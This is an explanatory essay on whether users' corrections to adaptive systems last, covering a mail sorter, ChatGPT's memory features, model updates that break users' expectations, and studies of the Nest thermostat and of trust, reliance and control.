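Before she confirmed the change, the program could have shown her how it would affect past decisions. In the invented log of her last 1,000 messages, making "meeting" neutral would have fixed ten decisions and spoiled 70. The program could also try several weaker ratios for "meeting" to find the one with the fewest errors.

Rerunning past decisions with the correction in place takes very little computing for a mail sorter. For a chatbot, the company would have to have the chatbot answer a sample of the user's old questions again. The user would also have to say which of the new answers were better than the old ones, because a chatbot has no folders from which to count mistakes.

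The program could also ask Alice what she meant, because it can't tell from her moving Bob's message whether she wants all mail about hockey in "sports", all of Bob's mail, or only this message. A written rule, such as "mail about hockey goes to 'sports', whoever sends it", makes this clear. Teso and colleagues point out that people understand the effects of editing a rule more easily than those of changing a weight or a training example, even though a single edit can affect many cases.

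One system keeps a user's rules separate from the model and applies them to its predictions without retraining it. This worked as a temporary patch, but the results got worse once the rules differed too much from what the model had learned. Another system generates new training examples from the rules and retrains the model on them, which worked better when the differences were large.

Rules can also conflict. If Alice adds a second rule that everything from her manager goes to "project", and her manager joins the hockey pool, the program needs a way to decide which rule to apply. It could ask her when the first message that matches both rules arrives, or find the conflict when she writes the second rule.

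## Whether a correction lasts while the system keeps adapting

A correction can apply to all the right decisions and still stop working a few months later, even if nobody withdraws it. The sorter keeps counting Alice's mail, its maker may replace the model, and a chatbot may rewrite its notes about a user in the background.

### How a correction fades

Alice's office pool begins with a draft, in which members take turns picking players, and her project produces draft reports. "Draft" has appeared twice in each folder, so the sorter treats it as neutral. Alice would rather find a report misfiled in "sports" than miss her turn to pick, so she tells the sorter to count "draft" as strong evidence for "sports". The sorter could not have learned this from its counts, which record only how common a word is in each folder, not which mistake would bother her more.

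EluciDebug, the prototype mail program from the previous section, has a place for corrections like this. Kulesza and colleagues estimate how common a word is in a folder as

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word has appeared in the folder's training messages. The sorter adds p to every count to avoid zeros. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, p rises, as if the word had appeared that many more times.

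Suppose that Alice's correction sets p to 20 for "draft" in "sports" and leaves it at 1 in "project". If we ignore the small effect on the totals, the ratio is now (20 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 7.3:1 for "sports". Alice has supplied 20 of the 22 occurrences behind the "sports" figure, or 91% of the evidence. Then more mail arrives:

| Times "draft" has appeared in each folder | Alice's share of the evidence for "sports" | Ratio in favour of "sports" |
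|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 7.3:1 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.9:1 |
| 200 | 9% | 1.1:1 |

By the last row, her correction has almost no effect, even though she was stating a preference, which more mail doesn't invalidate. This would be reasonable if she had been guessing how often the word appears in each folder, because 200 real occurrences are better evidence than a guess.

The correction may fade even faster if the sorter also learns from messages it filed itself. Once the ratio has weakened, some messages about the players' draft will end up in "project", and the sorter will count any that Alice overlooks as evidence that "draft" is a project word.

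Kulesza and colleagues noticed the problem and made p grow in proportion to F. In this example, p stays at 10 times F for "sports" and half of F for "project". When F reaches 200 in both folders, p is 2,000 for "sports" and 100 for "project", so the ratio between the folders is still (2,000 + 200) / (100 + 200), or 7.3:1. They did this because, in a study of learning thermostats by Yang and Newman that they cite, people stopped giving feedback to a system that seemed to ignore it.

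This repair causes a problem if the user's needs change. Suppose Alice leaves the pool, and "draft" now appears only in project mail. If her correction had faded, the word would become neutral after 19 more appearances in "project", when both figures reach 220. With the repair, the figure for "sports" stays at 2,200 and the one for "project" grows by 1.5 with each appearance, so it would take 1,267 more. Until then, the sorter will keep counting "draft" in her reports as evidence for "sports", because of a preference she has forgotten expressing.

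She can drag the bar back down, if she remembers it. Moving the reports one at a time would take much longer, because EluciDebug gives old and new labels equal weight. Kulesza and colleagues leave open what a program should do when a user's new labels contradict her old ones.

### Updates that improve accuracy and break expectations

So far only Alice's data has changed. Her mail program's maker may also replace the model, and the new one may be better on average but worse at something she relied on.

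*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the predictions for elderly patients when she should now be checking them.

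To measure how far an update avoids this, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C(old, new) = (number of cases that both versions get right) / (number of cases that the old version gets right)

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. To put invented numbers on the doctor's case, suppose the old version is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 980, and all 20 of the new version's errors are on patients the old one got right. The score is still high, at 930 / 950, or 0.98. But if all 20 errors are among 100 elderly patients, and the old version was right about all 100, accuracy for elderly patients has dropped from 100% to 80%. The overall score therefore needs a breakdown by the kinds of case that users care about.

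Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game. Paid participants labeled objects as defective or not, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay to have the right answer computed, for a net gain of zero. Someone who always accepted the advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin was wrong, such as on every blue square.

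After 75 of the game's 150 rounds, some participants got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group the update was compatible, so Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares. For another it introduced new kinds of error. The compatible update raised people's earnings, while the incompatible one left them worse off than people who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn its weaknesses. Their results eventually settled, so the harm came mainly from the transition. A system that updates every few weeks might never give its users time to recover.

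Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were always more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores (the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right) were only between 0.40 and 0.76. These scores may be unusually low, because most products add much less data between updates.

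Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they train for:

loss = L + λ × D

L is the new model's usual loss, and D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. With λ at 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice as much as any other mistake. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a later paper on the same method, notes that forcing an update to be compatible generally makes it less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly and the last ones reduced it more.

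A mail program could use the same idea to protect corrections. When Alice moves a message, she states the right answer for it. If she has moved 40 messages and a new model would file 34 of them where she put them, 85% of her corrections would survive. The company could run this test before installing the new model, give extra weight to the six failures, and tell her about any that remain. It could also let her postpone the switch. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*.

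### Advice that expires

An update can also invalidate the advice in an explanation. In an earlier example, a lender scored applicants by subtracting three times their debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and lent to those who scored 15 or above. It told an applicant with debts of £10,000 that an income of £45,000 would be enough. Suppose the lender then retrains its model, and the weight on debts rises from 3 to 3.3. When she returns with an income of £45,000, she scores 45 − 33 = 12, and the lender refuses her again.

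Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model on one set of data, generated counterfactual advice for people it had turned down, trained a second model on changed data, and checked whether people who had followed the advice would now succeed. They also tried a method of their own, which looks for advice that would survive a range of possible updates:

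arg min over x″, max over δ, of: loss(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

M_δ is the model after a change δ to its weights, and x″ is the person's data after following the advice. The loss is high if the changed model's decision is still a refusal. The cost of getting from her present situation, x, to x″ is c. The search alternates between finding the weight change that would most damage the current advice and adjusting the advice to withstand it.

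If either weight may shift by up to 10%, the worst combination for our applicant is an income weight of 0.9 and a debt weight of 3.3. She would then need an income of just over £53,300, since 0.9 × 53.3 − 33 is about 15. The safer target is £8,300 higher than the original one.

For simple linear models, with advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues as the comparison, these were the results:

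| What changed in the data | Ordinary advice that still worked | Robust advice that still worked | Average cost, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in German credit records | 54% | 94% | 1.0 / 3.1 |
| Later years of small business loans in California | 31% | 98% | 3.6 / 3.1 |
| Students at a different Portuguese school | 29% | 67% | 8.4 / 10.9 |

The second row most closely resembles a lender retraining its model over time, and in that row less than a third of the ordinary advice remained valid. Moving a model to a different school is a more drastic change than most updates. The robust advice usually took more effort to follow, although in the second row it took slightly less. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) had already proved that there is a trade-off between how hard advice is to follow and how likely it is to fail after an update.

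Robust advice requires the applicant to change more so that the advice still holds if the lender changes its model. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the lender promise to honour the stated terms for a fixed period, which puts the burden on the lender instead. That seems fairer when the lender decides when to retrain, and the promise also covers updates larger than anyone had allowed for.

### What a log must keep

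An update can make earlier decisions harder to explain. A log that records only "model version 12, note 7" is useless if the company has deleted version 12 or the system has rewritten note 7. ChatGPT rewrites its notes. In an example from OpenAI, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that she went there in July 2026. Someone who looked up that note in August to explain a reply from June would find a sentence that did not exist when ChatGPT wrote the reply.

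To explain a past decision, a log therefore needs:

- the input and the result
- the text or numbers that the system held about the user at that moment, copied in full
- the corrections that were in force, with their dates
- a copy of the model, or an explanation computed before the company replaced it
- for a chatbot, the instructions and settings that it ran with

A log like this can also show why a correction stopped working. Suppose the sorter put messages about the players' draft in "sports" in September but puts them in "project" in March. The company can run a March message through September's model with March's word counts. If the message goes to "project", the new counts are enough to explain the change. The company can then try March's model with September's counts to see whether the model update alone would have had the same effect. If either change is enough by itself, as with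 the two notes about Singapore, restoring only the old model or only the old counts won't bring the correction back.

A complete log also preserves things the user wanted to delete, such as a note about an illness. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. This is a compromise between privacy and explanation, but the logs are the company's, so they don't help users investigate for themselves.

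### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, which behave differently after a correction. Saved memories are separate entries in a list, and a user can edit or delete each one. On some plans, she can also view earlier versions. Saved memories stay the same until someone or something changes them, which helps corrections last but means that entries go out of date.

The second kind is a summary that ChatGPT compiles from past chats and keeps updating. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 to supplement saved memories, and in June 2026 began to release a more capable one that can work without them. Users can read the summary, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. But OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit less relevant details and details from sources it doesn't display individually. Users who no longer see a mistake in the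 summary therefore can't be sure that it is gone from ChatGPT's memory.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also shown sources under some personalised replies, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. The user can open a source, mark it as irrelevant, or in some cases correct or delete it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the summary, which shows what ChatGPT holds, is meant to complement these sources, which show what it used for a given answer. OpenAI warns that the list of sources may also leave things out, and Axios described it at launch as showing "some of the context".

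A user can find the record she wants to change through the sources, but she can't tell from them whether the correction worked. Singapore may disappear from the list while something unlisted still causes the system to bring it up.

### Correcting, hiding and deleting

A user who wants ChatGPT to stop acting on a fact can do several things, and most of them leave a copy somewhere:

| Action | Effect | What remains |
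|---|---|---|
| Correct the summary or a saved memory | ChatGPT has the new version to work from | The chat containing the old statement |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The original source |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT no longer uses that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | The chat is gone from her history | Any separate saved memory made from it |
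| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | The summary is gone and memory is off | Past chats |
| Disconnect an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT can't consult it in future | Past chats that used its contents |

Suppose a user mentioned her trip to Singapore in a chat, and ChatGPT saved a memory of it and included it in the summary. She also has an itinerary in her ChatGPT file library and a hotel confirmation in a connected Gmail account. The trip is now recorded in five places, so if she deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT could still pick up the trip from any of the other four. In its instructions for removing a fact, OpenAI tells users to go through all of these places, including archived chats.

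A deleted fact can also return if the user turns memory off and later turns it on again, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. Deletions can take time to spread through the system, so a user who deletes a note and immediately repeats her question may wrongly conclude that the deletion failed.

She can run a better test by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized" before it starts. This stops ChatGPT from using her memories, custom instructions and plugins. If Singapore comes up in a normal chat but not in this one, personalisation is probably the cause, though she still won't know which copy ChatGPT used.

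Whether hiding a fact is enough depends on what the user objects to. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own chats. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. Others didn't mind that an accurate inference existed but wanted to limit who could use it. An option like "Don't mention this again" at least partly addresses concerns about use, but it leaves wrong inferences in place. Deleting a wrong inference may not be enough either, because the system could draw it again from the same messages.

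Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, give a further reason to doubt that hiding works for false records. They gave a language model 300 questions in which a claim stored in its memory conflicted with evidence in front of it. When the software inserted the stored memories word for word, they misled the model 92% of the time. The researchers then tried filtering the memories and adding headings that specified what the model could use each one for, but the stored claims still misled it in 82% to 86% of cases. Without memories, the figure was necessarily zero, because there was no stored claim to mislead the model.

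Liu and Ding did not test ChatGPT, and an instruction not to mention a fact differs from a heading about its proper use. Another language model judged the answers, and nobody checked its judgements on these questions by hand. But the size of the effect suggests that a user with a false record should delete it instead of telling the chatbot to disregard it. The same filters also made the model 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to miss preferences it should have used, so companies can't solve the problem simply by filtering more strictly.

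### Who writes the memories

A user can correct a memory only if she knows it exists, and ChatGPT writes most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data that 80 people had obtained from OpenAI under European data protection law and then donated. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. The user's message contained a request such as "remember" or "note that" in only 84 cases (4%), and ChatGPT created the other entries without one.

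In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found nearly the same share in a larger and very different group. Of 7,051 memory updates for 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 95% followed a message with no request to remember anything. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in four languages and allowed for misspellings.

Both studies relied on lists of keywords, so they would have missed a request like "from now on, call me Sam", and the true share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower than they reported. Unrequested memories also aren't necessarily wrong or unwelcome. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had said. The other 16% had weaker support, and users would most need to see those.

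Zaman and Hoque also describe how temporary facts become lasting ones. For example, a user asks about a cough, and ChatGPT stores a note that the user has a persistent cough. The note may have been accurate that day, but it has no expiry date, so it remains after it should have been dropped. Alice had the opposite problem with "draft", where her correction faded when it should have lasted.

Both studies examined saved memories, and the second study's data ends in February 2026, so neither covers the summary that OpenAI released in June. The summary should handle the passage of time better, since that was one of OpenAI's main reasons for building it. But ChatGPT compiles it without being asked, so users probably initiate an even smaller share of its contents.

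Neither study was designed to measure whether corrections last. OpenAI's tests come closer, because one checks whether ChatGPT follows preferences from earlier chats, and OpenAI's examples of a preference include an instruction not to mention a certain person again. OpenAI reports that the new system does this better than its predecessors, but an outside test of whether corrections last would have to follow the same ones for months, through several updates.

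*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* provides some evidence from a smaller system, a companion chatbot called PAIR that was designed to carry users' corrections from one conversation to the next. Nineteen people used it for 14 days, in 1,093 sessions. PAIR still lost some of their corrections and repeated advice that no longer suited their circumstances. Participants' ratings of its helpfulness rose over the same two weeks, so a company that tracked only those ratings would not have noticed the lost corrections.

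### Memory in files the user can open

Some assistants store their memory in a form that is easier to inspect. After reviewing his ChatGPT memories on the day of the June update, the blogger Reece (2026) wrote that the AI agent OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex keep theirs in Markdown files, which he called "fairly transparent". Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks, so any text editor can open it.

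Such files have some clear advantages over ChatGPT's summary for someone who wants a correction to last. She can search all of them for "Singapore" instead of asking the chatbot what it remembers. She can also save a copy after a correction and compare it with the files a month later. If the agent has changed the line back, she will see exactly what it wrote.

Files show what the agent has stored but not which lines affected a given answer, which ChatGPT's sources are meant to show. The agent can still rewrite the files, and many people would rather not maintain a folder of notes about themselves. The best arrangement would probably be to list sources under each reply and link them to a complete record and its history.

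### Keeping corrections apart from what the system learns

Several of these failures occur because the system stores a user's correction among its own conclusions, where later evidence can outweigh it or a rewrite can remove it. Kay's dated lists of evidence avoid this, because a resolver can always give the user's statement priority.

If the correction takes priority forever, the problem of Alice's project reports returns. A program could instead check for signs that she has changed her mind, and the best sign is her own behaviour. Her moving 12 reports out of "sports" is probably evidence of her preference, while "draft" appearing more often in project mail is not. After she moves them, the program could show her this message: "In September you set 'draft' as a sports word. Since then you have moved 12 messages containing it to 'project'. Keep the setting?"

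The system could also ask at the start how long a correction should last. When Alice makes her correction, she knows that the players' draft ends in October, whereas a correction about a home town or a diet usually has no end date. Similarly, a chatbot could treat "I'm back from Singapore" as a dated statement that overrides older notes about the trip. If the user then writes in November that she needs a hotel near Marina Bay, the chatbot would have reason to ask whether she is going back, rather than revive the notes from July.

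## What opaque adaptation does to trust and control over time

A program can ask Alice whether "draft" should still count as a sports word, but only if she is still paying attention to it. After a year with her mail sorter, she may have stopped checking the folders because it rarely makes mistakes, or because her corrections never seemed to work. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure four things that people often lump together as "trust":

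| | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the belief that the system will do its job | Rating scales, such as agreement from 1 to 7 with "I would trust this model" |
| Reliance | Behaviour: letting the system do the work | Counts of how often people use its suggestions or skip a check |
| Perceived control | The feeling of being able to influence the system | Ratings of how far people felt in control |
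| Actual control | Whether the user's actions change what the system does, in the way she intended | A comparison of what the system does with and without the action, as in the audits of YouTube's buttons |

A person can be high on one of these and low on another. Someone who gets 100 messages a day may distrust a sorter but still rely on it because she has no time to sort them herself.

### When more trust is a mistake

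Suppose that it takes Alice five seconds to check where a message went, and two minutes to deal with the consequences if she misses one that went to the wrong folder. For every 100 messages, she loses this much time:

| Share of messages misfiled | If she checks them all | If she checks none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

If checking a message takes a user 5 seconds and a missed error takes her 120, she should stop checking once the sorter misfiles fewer than about 4% of her messages. If it misfiles 10%, an explanation that merely sounds convincing can persuade her to stop checking and lose nearly 12 minutes per 100 messages. If it misfiles only 1%, she wastes about six minutes per 100 by continuing to check them all. Her trust should therefore rise and fall with the sorter's reliability.

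Wrong suggestions can make people slower to use correct ones. In *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, Tsandilas and schraefel asked 12 people to find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50, with four or eight names highlighted as suggestions. The highlighted names included the right country in 100%, 80% or 60% of the tasks. When the right country was highlighted, people took an average of 2.3 seconds to select it if the suggestions were always right, but 2.7 seconds if they were right only 60% of the time. Tsandilas and schraefel interpret this slowdown as lower reliance on the suggestions. Nine of the 12 people also believed that the 60% version failed more than half the time.

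### Living with a learning thermostat

Laboratory tasks like this last about an hour, but people live with a thermostat for years. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied 19 American households that had bought the first version of the Nest. They interviewed 23 people between February and September 2012, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. By the end, most households had used the thermostat for one to nine months, and one had abandoned it.

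Most participants liked the Nest, mainly because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these kept regular hours, but eight said its learning did not work well.

Participants' main complaint was that the Nest could not distinguish a habit from an exception. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the thermostat treated this as his new routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. In February he had told the researchers that the Nest understood what he found comfortable, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it.

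The Nest thermostat did not explain its behaviour, so people had to guess. One participant couldn't tell whether it had finished learning. Another found that Auto-Away, a feature meant to save energy when nobody was home, had stopped switching on. He suspected that he had taught it to do this by telling it too often that he was in. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement. Because his first explanation was wrong, he had been trying to correct his own behaviour instead of moving the device.

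A third man was working at home when Auto-Away came on and let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He switched the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, and he regretted switching the feature off. He left it off anyway, because he expected the same mistake to happen again. He could turn Auto-Away on or off, but he could not correct the fault that made him distrust it.

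People stopped correcting the schedule for several reasons. Some were satisfied with it. Others found that the Nest memorised every adjustment, so they began to ration their adjustments or decided it was easier to write the schedule themselves. One man adjusted the temperature constantly in his first week, found the resulting schedule "all over the map", erased it, and from then on made no more than three changes a day. After nine months, he reported that the Nest had stopped learning altogether. This happened after he deleted some temporary changes it had memorised, and he assumed it was probably his own fault.

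Most people also looked less often at their schedule and the record of their energy use once they had an acceptable schedule. Checking less often is reasonable when a thermostat works, but it lets faults go unnoticed. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away sometimes failed to come on while everyone was out. One participant discovered this only after several days, in the hottest week of the year.

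Many participants couldn't tell whether the Nest saved them energy. Nest has reported savings of 19.8% on cooling and 16.2% on heating in peak seasons, but it compared the Nest with a thermostat held at one constant temperature, the 90th percentile for each household. This overstates the savings if people would otherwise have turned the heating down at night. Most participants who were confident they had saved energy watched their usage and changed the settings themselves.

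Yang and Newman propose a button for marking an adjustment as an exception, so that the thermostat would ignore it when learning. They also suggest explaining the system in small pieces during ordinary use, because people wanted to understand it only when something went wrong. For example, when someone turns the heat up, the display could show whether tomorrow's schedule will change.

The households were unusual. In 18 of the 19, a man was in charge of the thermostat, and most participants were well off and interested in technology. Other families might have given up sooner or never looked at the schedule. The study also had no comparison group using a Nest that explained its decisions, so it can't show how much explanations would have helped.

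### Predictability and accuracy

If people lose control because they can't predict a system, designers might prefer a simple rule to a more accurate one that users can't follow. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this choice with 23 volunteers and a modified version of Microsoft Word. Participants found and clicked a series of buttons, using the usual menus or an extra toolbar of eight buttons that kept changing.

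In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight buttons they had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, its contents were random, apart from a fixed share of tasks in which it contained the right button. That share was 50% or 70% in both versions. Each participant tried all four combinations:

| | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
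| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Found it frustrating (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Time for the whole task | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |

Accuracy and predictability both made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them faster and more willing to use the toolbar. These users would have been better off with a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time than with a predictable one that was right half the time. Unlike most of Tsandilas and schraefel's participants, they also judged reliability well, estimating the two levels of accuracy at 50% and 69% on average.

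Gajos and colleagues fixed the contents of the random toolbar in advance, so participants couldn't affect it. Yet their ratings of control rose from 3.2 to 4.3 when the toolbar became more accurate. People apparently feel in control partly because they are getting what they want. If so, Alice could feel in control of a sorter as long as it sorted things the way she wanted, and only discover that she couldn't change it after its first serious mistake.

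The experiment is weak evidence against the value of predictability in general. When the toolbar was wrong, participants wasted only a glance, and they had no faults to correct. Unlike them, someone who wants to change a thermostat's schedule has to predict what her adjustment will do.

### Explaining mistakes that people cannot fix

Explanations might restore trust in a system that people find unpredictable, but they also draw attention to its faults. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues studied this in *No Explainability without Accountability* with a mail sorter much like Alice's. Their sorter used naive Bayes to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. After training on only 16 messages, it was right about 76% of the time.

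The 180 participants imagined that they were evaluating the sorter for their boss's inbox, and each reviewed 20 of its predictions. Half of them saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third of the participants could only watch, a third corrected or confirmed each prediction, and a third named three words that ought to count. The sorter did not use this feedback during the session, so that ratings would not depend on how well it learned. Participants who gave feedback knew this, but expected the sorter to learn from it afterwards. This share of each group agreed that using the sorter would frustrate them:

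| | No feedback | Correcting predictions | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanations | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Frustration was highest when people received explanations but could not respond. Explanations raised frustration by 23 to 35 percentage points whether or not people could respond, and the increase was not significantly larger for those who couldn't. Explanations and feedback seem to have had separate effects that roughly offset each other, since people who received explanations and could give feedback by naming words were about as frustrated as people who had neither.

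Trust ratings followed the same pattern, falling with explanations and rising with feedback. Participants had good reason to trust the sorter less, because it got five of the 20 messages wrong and its highlighted words often made no sense to them. When Smith-Renner and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 180 people and a sorter that was right 94% of the time, explanations no longer made a significant difference to frustration. People who saw them often remarked that the sorter was using sensible words. A product team that measures success by satisfaction might see the first result as a reason to remove explanations, even though they helped people recognise a poor sorter.

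With the better sorter, asking users for too much feedback could also lower trust. People who had to name words without seeing the ones the sorter used trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and gave no feedback. They may have wondered why a program that seemed to work required so much feedback, or how it would use their answers.

Participants also misunderstood how such systems learn. In the first experiment, 53% of those who gave no feedback thought the sorter would now correctly sort a message it had previously got wrong. Some said that such programs improve with practice. A user who believes this has less reason to correct a mistake, because she expects the system to detect it without her help.

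### When giving feedback lowers trust

*No Explainability without Accountability* suggests that people trust a system more if they can correct it. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt et al., 2020) found that giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response.

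*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) expanded that study and added two more experiments. In the first of the three, people reviewed a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Separately, the researchers led some people to believe the program was learning from them, although its accuracy never changed.

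People who corrected boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than people who did not. Believing the program was learning made no significant difference. People in every group thought it was getting worse.

The other two experiments used a program that sorted texts by topic, and people corrected its list of the most relevant words. This time, correcting had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and every group thought the program was getting better, although it wasn't. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. A box is either around the object or not, so each correction exposes an error. The choice of the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people changing the list may feel that they are adapting the program to their own way of thinking.

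This can't be the whole explanation, because whether a message is about hockey is not a matter of opinion, and in Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, correcting such predictions raised trust. Another part of the explanation may be that the questions about accuracy and trust concerned different times. People were asked whether the sorter could tell hockey from baseball, which concerns its present accuracy, and whether they would trust it with the boss's mail, which concerns the future. Compared with people who gave no feedback, those who named words thought the sorter less accurate, but they said they would trust it more and expected it to improve more. Correcting a system may therefore make people think less of its current performance but expect more improvement.

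Alice will forgive an inaccurate sorter for a while if she believes her corrections are improving it. If their effect fades, as it did with her correction to "draft", she loses her reason to be patient and still remembers the errors.

### Controls that do nothing

A company can also satisfy users with a control that doesn't work. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had the slider, even though it only shuffled the posts. They easily found ways to explain how the feed matched their chosen setting.

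Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 people drawn at random from the US population. Some had no slider, some had one that worked, and some had one that shuffled the feed. They also varied whether the feed was in chronological or random order, because the original result had several possible explanations:

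- People expected the slider to improve the feed, and judged the feed accordingly.
- They enjoyed clicking something and seeing a change.
- They liked having a control available, whether or not they used it.
- They preferred a shuffled feed because it was more varied.

The fake slider increased satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Only people who used a slider became more satisfied, which fits the first explanation. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt that people are so easily fooled. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

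These results are reassuring, but they don't show that users can identify a broken control. Hsu and colleagues point out that social media companies seldom document exactly what a setting does or give users a way to check. Facebook once let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" while still sharing it with outside apps that those friends used. Users could not have discovered this from their feeds. The company eventually paid a $5 billion settlement.

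### Handing control back at the right moment

Someone who has to approve everything a system does has a great deal of actual control, but may not feel that she does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested three ways of sharing control with 450 people. Each participant supplied real personal details, including some that they did not want others to know. An agent based on a language model then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. It worked in one of three ways:

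- It asked for approval before sending every message.
- It sent messages by itself but asked for approval if a separate model detected sensitive information.
- It sent everything without asking.

The experiment also varied whether the agent had access to all of the person's details, only the harmless ones, or none. People trusted the agent least when it had all their details, but this drop in trust was smaller when the agent asked for approval only at risky moments. People also felt more in control with this approach than when they approved every message, although they had fewer chances to intervene. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and leave them feeling responsible for everything.

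Among people whose agent had access to everything, 68% of those consulted at risky moments noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% amounts to three people and could easily be chance. The stronger finding is that more than a third of these participants failed to notice the disclosure of something they had marked as private.

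The detector also missed about 16% of the messages that revealed sensitive information. An agent that asks only when it detects a risk sends those messages without asking, so the person feels more in control but has less control over them. People who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust, so at least some of them seem to have noticed.

A mail sorter could work the same way, filing most messages silently and leaving the doubtful ones for Alice to decide. This would suit her better than approving every message, as long as she remembers that it wouldn't show her the messages it misfiled with high confidence.

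### After the first hour

Gajos and colleagues' sessions took less than an hour, Smith-Renner and colleagues' took about 23 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues' took 12 to 15 minutes. Experiments this short can show how people react to a new system, but not whether they will still be correcting it a year later.

Short experiments also miss rare faults. Someone who receives 5,000 messages a year will encounter a fault that affects one in 200 about 25 times, and her trust will depend on what happened when she tried to correct it. They also leave out updates that change a system's weaknesses after she has learned them, and the gradual loss of interest that Yang and Newman observed. Any study that ended in February, when the thermostat owner was happy, would have counted the case as a success and missed that the owner was ready to uninstall the thermostat in August.

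In longer studies, average trust among the remaining users can rise even if no individual trusts the product more, because people who give up on it stop using it. If ten people rate their trust at 3 out of 7 and another ten rate it at 5, the average is 4. If half of the first group then leave, the average rises to 4.3, although no one has changed their opinion. A study therefore has to count the people who left and ask them why they did.

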